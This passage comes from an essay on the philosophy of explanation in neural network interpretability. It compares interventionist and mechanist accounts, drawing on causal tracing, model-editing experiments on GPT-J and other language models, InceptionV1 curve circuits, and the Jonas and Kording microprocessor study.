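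They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, already knew. For each fact, they measured how much of the right answer's probability returned when they restored five neighbouring MLP layers. They then used ROME, the editing method that Meng and colleagues had developed, to insert a false answer at each of nine layers. One such edit would make the model place the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden. They scored an edit by

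(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the false answer. If an edit raises that probability from 0.02 to 0.99, for example, it scores 0.99.

The correlation between the tracing result and the edit's score was −0.13 at layer 6, where researchers usually edit GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

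These figures may exaggerate the point, because ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer except the last, leaving little variation in success for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods and other measures of success. They also tried changing the task to erasing a fact, strengthening it, or making the model give the right answer even when noise obscured the subject's name. The last task closely resembles causal tracing and gave the clearest positive relationship, but tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation in any of the tasks.

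Hase and colleagues think tracing shows where activations carry information about a fact during a run, whereas editing shows where changing the weights would best alter the answer, so they don't conclude that tracing is wrong. They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information the model builds up in others: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) reports a case in which successful edits were even less informative. Wang and Veitch began with a method that Kenneth Li and colleagues had developed to make a model more truthful. The method uses probes to find the 16 attention heads, out of 1,024 in a 7-billion-parameter model, whose activations best distinguish true answers from false ones, and then adds a fixed vector to each of those heads. Wang and Veitch confirmed that this worked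 much better than editing 16 random heads the same way, which looks like good evidence that the chosen heads have a special role in truthfulness.

Wang and Veitch then replaced the fixed vectors with edits trained to make true answers more likely. Editing the 16 chosen heads this way worked about as well as editing all 1,024, but editing random heads often worked just as well. When they edited 24 random heads one at a time, five of the edits were as effective, though none of those five heads had scored highly with the probes. They conclude that the success of an edit can't by itself show that a behaviour is located where the edit was made.

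The single-head edits are less local than they sound. If o is the list of outputs from all 32 heads in a layer, the edit changes the residual stream by

(a · o) W b

Here a and b are vectors learned in training, and W is the part of the model's weights that carries the edited head's output into the stream. The edit can change the stream only through that head, but its strength, a · o, can depend on all 32 heads. Training also gives the edit information about which answers are true. So the experiment shows that researchers can steer the model through many different heads, but not that all those heads normally affect its truthfulness. This supports Wang and Veitch's conclusion, because a successful edit at the original 16 heads doesn't show that those heads normally affect it either.

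### Better answers to what-if questions

An interventionist can say that the transistor result explains something, though very little. It shows only what would happen if that transistor stayed on while a particular program started. Woodward's standards of stability, specificity and proportionality, which he discussed together in a 2010 paper on causation in biology, help describe a better explanation.

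A causal relation is stable if it still holds when background conditions change. The link between the transistor and Donkey Kong is unstable, because a slightly different program could break it. An adder carries a 1 whenever both inputs are 1, whichever program is running.

Specificity is how finely a cause controls its effect. A radio's tuning dial and power switch both affect what a listener hears, but the dial is more specific because different positions bring in different stations. The transistor is like the switch, because forcing it on stops the game but doesn't let anyone choose what happens in it. The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small are closer to a dial, because changing the name or position information in their output shifts the model's preference between "Mary" and "John" by a predictable amount.

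People also call a cause specific if it has only one effect. In that sense, a transistor whose removal stops only Donkey Kong looks very specific, but that may be because Jonas and Kording tried only three games.

Proportionality requires a cause to include enough detail to account for the effect, and no more. The philosopher Stephen Yablo imagined a pigeon that pecks at anything red. If it pecks at a scarlet triangle, it is better to say that it pecked because the triangle was red than because it was scarlet, since any other shade of red would have had the same result. Similarly, if any of several faults would have kept the carry at 0, it is better to say that the game failed because the adder lost its carry than to name the transistor responsible.

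Together these standards favour the engineer's description over a list of transistors, and they rely only on causal relations. This matters because we can already use the simulation to answer any what-if question about the chip, yet Jonas and Kording don't think that having it means understanding the chip.

But we can't use the standards to choose a level of description until we say which effect we want to explain. The missing carry is the proportional cause of the game's failure, but to explain why every wire had the voltage it did, we need to know which transistor failed. Similarly, "the prompt named France" is proportional to a language model's answer "Paris", but explaining the exact logit of "Paris" requires the exact activations.

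The editing results don't conflict with interventionism, because restoring an activation and changing a weight are different interventions that answer different what-if questions. An interventionist could also say that naming one head as the place that controls truthfulness is disproportionate if editing any of several others would work as well. Perhaps the successful edits all write a similar vector into the residual stream, and that vector would then be the better cause to cite. Comparing the vectors would test this.

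Millière and Buckner also want interventions to do more than show that damage has effects. Early neural network researchers often disabled units at random and found that performance declined gradually, which taught them about networks in general but didn't show what any particular unit did. Millière and Buckner prefer experiments that target a part with a suspected role and check whether the behaviour changes as it should if the part has that role. They also warn against the "re-description fallacy". Someone who says that a language model only predicts the next token, or only multiplies matrices, has described it correctly but hasn't settled any question about its causal organisation.

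### How the parts work together

On the mechanist view, what the transistor result lacks is organisation. To explain a system, researchers have to say what its parts do and how they work together to produce the behaviour. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, think that AI researchers should look for this in the way biologists do, with three activities that support one another:

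- **Decomposition** breaks the behaviour down into simpler functions.
- **Localization** assigns each function to a part of the system.
- **Recomposition** puts the parts back together to see whether they produce the behaviour.

In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Rabiza (2026) recommends the same strategy for explainable AI and illustrates it with research from OpenAI and Anthropic.

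Kästner and Crook's main example is work by Nick Cammarata, Chris Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. They found neurons that respond to curves and wanted to know how the network detects curves. First they generated images that strongly activated each neuron in the early layers, and grouped the neurons by what those images contained, such as lines, curves or contrasts of colour. Then they followed the connections back from the curve neurons towards the input. Simple edge filters feed into detectors for short lines, which feed into detectors for longer lines and rough curves, and these combine into detectors for curves. The circuit runs through five layers and has about 50,000 parameters.

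The researchers considered whether the neurons were really detecting particular curved objects. They used artificial images to vary the colour of a curve and whether it was filled in, and the neurons responded to curves regardless. Finally, they built an artificial circuit, setting its weights by hand to follow the structure they had described. It responded to the same images in much the same way as the original.

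That last test is much more demanding than showing that damage to the circuit impairs performance. A list of the transistors that, when damaged, stop Donkey Kong from running wouldn't help anyone build an adder. But the original network might do the same job by a different method from the rebuilt one. The researchers' evidence is stronger because they traced the design from the network's weights before rebuilding it.

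Kästner and Crook also argue that knowing how a network is organised helps predict its failures. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. A method that highlights the important parts of an image would show that the label mattered, but not why. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which explains the mistake and suggests that other labels would cause similar mistakes.

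A complete record of what happened leaves out how the steps are organised, that is, which steps belong together and what they do as a group. The simulation of the microprocessor produces about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second, including the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. A process theorist could find in that record an unbroken series of steps from input to picture. Jonas and Kording had the whole record, but with the methods they tried, they would not have discovered from it that the chip fetches and decodes instructions.

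A mechanist might say that researchers who trace facts try to localise "storing the fact" before decomposing it into steps. To complete a sentence about the University of Madrid, a model may have to recognise the name, retrieve several things about the university, select its location and move that information to the end of the prompt. An edit to any of these steps could change the answer. If so, it isn't surprising that the best layer to edit is a poor guide to where the activations carry the fact.

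Critics may object that a model like GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, is too complicated for this approach. Kästner and Crook reply that nobody has to examine every parameter, because patterns often recur, and that a fairly abstract description may be enough. They concede that the work takes a lot of time and money. Their optimism seems justified for curve detectors, but InceptionV1's first five layers do only a small part of what AI models do, and that part is unusually easy to explain.

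### What does a component represent?

Researchers who explain a network often say that an activation represents something, such as a country or a curve. Millière and Buckner take three requirements for this from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding:

1. The activation carries information about the thing.
2. The activation affects the model's behaviour in a way that is relevant to the task.
3. The activation can misrepresent the thing.

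The microprocessor shows why the first requirement isn't enough. Jonas and Kording compared how often each transistor switched on at different brightnesses of the latest pixel on the screen. A few switched on much more often at certain brightnesses, much like neurons in an animal's visual system. But the transistors they show don't directly control the pixel's brightness, and probably just behave differently at different stages of the game.

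The second requirement calls for an intervention. Patching the France activation into head L9H8 of GPT-2 small should make the model more likely to answer "Paris", not just less likely to answer "Berlin". Millière and Buckner add that the change shouldn't result simply from pushing the model into a state unlike any in its training.

The third requirement is harder to test. After the patch, the head has an activation that normally goes with France even though the prompt names Germany, and the model answers "Paris". That is some evidence that the head can misrepresent the country, but the researcher caused the error. Stronger evidence would be a prompt about Germany on which the head has its France activation and the model answers "Paris" without any patch.

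Even a natural mistake can be hard to interpret. A neuron in CLIP that responds to the word "phone" on an apple seems to misrepresent the apple as a phone, but the response is correct if the neuron represents either phones or the word "phone". To decide whether an activation misrepresents something, we must first decide what it is supposed to represent, and recordings and patches alone may not settle that.

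Harding's three requirements don't apply to every explanation. L10H0, the head that Lv and colleagues compared to an amplifier, may be important for naming capitals without representing any country. Meeting all three requirements also wouldn't show how a component works with other components. The requirements are best seen as a test of one common kind of claim within an explanation, that a component represents something.

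### Simplicity and unification

Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi suggest judging explanations of networks by explanatory virtues, the qualities that scientists and philosophers use to compare theories. These include simplicity and unification (accounting for many different facts with the same few ideas).

The virtues help explain why the engineer's account of the microprocessor is a good one. Without it, the effects of damaging each of 3,510 transistors on three games are 10,530 separate facts. Someone who knows that many of those transistors belong to a few shared circuits can explain many of the results together and make predictions about a fourth game.

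But an explanation can be simple and wrong, like "This is the Donkey Kong transistor." In the small network with y = 3h + 0k, the formula y = 3k is as simple as y = 3h, but it wrongly predicts that changing k will change y. Virtues such as simplicity are therefore more useful for choosing among explanations that have passed causal tests than for replacing those tests.

It is also unclear why a simpler explanation should be more likely to describe what a network does, since training doesn't necessarily favour methods that people find simple. A researcher might prefer the simpler of two accurate explanations only because it is easier to use, which is a good reason but not evidence that the other is false.

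### Does the evidence support the claim?

Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to state exactly what quantity they want to measure and which explanations they can't distinguish with their evidence. Joshi and colleagues use the analogy of two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at the filings or weighing them won't reveal the difference, but holding a magnet near them will. Similarly, if the sentiment and the topic of a text always change together in the data, no analysis of that data alone can show which of them an activation tracks.

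They apply this to three common methods:

| Method | What researchers would like to claim | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Its features are the model's unique set of concepts | The features reconstruct the activations well while few are active at once |
| Automatic description of a feature | The feature corresponds to the concept in the description | The description predicts when the feature is active in new text |
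| Circuit discovery | This circuit is a key mediator of the behaviour | Ablating the circuit changes the behaviour on the prompts tested |

This approach works well for the editing experiments. Hase and colleagues measured the effect of restoring an activation and the effect of changing a weight, and one need not predict the other. In Wang and Veitch's experiment, a successful edit doesn't show which of several heads, if any, is normally responsible, because edits at all of them work.

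However, a claim can match its evidence and still explain very little. For example, "Forcing this transistor on stops Donkey Kong from starting" describes exactly what Jonas and Kording tested. Matching claims to evidence, as Joshi and colleagues recommend, can prevent researchers from exaggerating such a result, but they need another way to decide which results are worth looking for.

### Must mechanists and interventionists disagree?

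The philosophers Gabriel Siegel and Carl Craver think that much of the argument between mechanists and interventionists comes from confusing two questions. In *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, Siegel and Craver (2023) give the example of Anna, who heats a balloon with a hairdryer until it pops. The ideal gas law says that

pV = nRT

where p is the gas's pressure, V its volume, n the amount of gas, R a constant and T the temperature. If the pressure stays the same, raising the temperature from 300 to 330 kelvin increases the volume by 10%. So the law helps to explain why the balloon popped. It doesn't explain why gases expand when heated, because it only describes that fact more precisely. To explain it, we need to know what the molecules are doing.

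Salmon denied that the gas law explained even the popping, because it leaves out the molecules that carry momentum to the balloon's skin. Siegel and Craver disagree. They accept Woodward's account of causes and use mechanisms to explain why a causal relation holds. They think Woodward is wrong to accuse mechanists like Craver of rejecting every explanation that leaves out the mechanism, and that mechanists such as Machamer and Bogen are wrong to treat interventionism as a rival.

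The same distinction applies to GPT-2 small. "The prompt named France" explains why the model answered "Paris" this time, but not how it gets from countries to capitals. We need to describe some of its internal organisation to explain that. Siegel and Craver don't require every detail, and they deny that adding more details always makes an explanation better.

They argue that interventionism needs to be supplemented to answer this second kind of question, because some true what-if claims explain nothing about a mechanism. Suppose that a brain region becomes active when people use their memory, that removing it stops them from remembering, and that stimulating it makes them report memories. The region might still not be part of the memory mechanism. Its activity might be a side effect, its removal might have made a neighbouring area swell, and the stimulation might have spread to other regions.

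The first of these cases is a good one, but the swelling is a poor objection to Woodward. If the operation affects memory through a neighbouring area without going through the region, it is a fat-handed intervention, which his conditions already exclude. Spreading stimulation is harder to classify. If it spreads from the region along its normal connections, the region does influence memory, and we need to ask whether it also does so without stimulation. An interventionist can investigate this too, by blocking the connection during ordinary remembering and measuring the effect.

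The two views are even closer in the case of a network. If being part of a mechanism means carrying the prompt's influence to the answer, as Craver and colleagues largely concede, then a mechanist finds the parts by asking Woodward's kind of question about the activations in between. The mechanist also insists that we ask about those activations and how they combine. Siegel and Craver leave open whether we can also use specificity and proportionality, which philosophers developed for ordinary causes, to decide how far to divide a mechanism into parts.

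### Disputes about facts and disputes about a word

Some of these disagreements are about facts that experiments could settle. Researchers can check whether damaging a transistor stops other games, whether a circuit still matters on new prompts, and whether edits elsewhere work equally well. They can also check whether an edit uses a route that is active in ordinary runs, and whether a circuit built by hand fails on the same inputs as the original. Wang and Veitch's results count against the claim that a head is *the* place where a model controls its truthfulness, whatever one thinks an explanation is.

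Whether the transistor result is a shallow explanation or no explanation at all is a different kind of dispute. Hitchcock and Woodward's account implies that it is a shallow explanation, at least of why the game fails to start. A mechanist who wants to know how the chip works would say that the result doesn't explain that. The two sides can agree about what the transistor does, what would happen in other programs and what an engineer knows that the experimenter doesn't. Either side could also accept Jonas and Kording's description of the causal relationship as "incredibly superficial".

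Other disagreements depend on what people want an explanation for. Someone who wants to make a model more truthful can use any attention head where an edit has that effect. Someone who wants to monitor its truthfulness by watching a few heads needs evidence that the model can't become less truthful without those heads changing, and successful edits don't show this. These two people can disagree about whether the edits are enough evidence without either being wrong about what explanation is.

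The choice of word can still have consequences. Kästner and Crook point out that the European Commission's 2021 proposal for regulating AI required the people overseeing a high-risk system to "fully understand" its capacities and limitations. A company might have thousands of accurate ablation results for its model but no account of how the parts work together. Someone applying such a rule would have to decide whether the company understands its model, and couldn't settle that by running more ablations.
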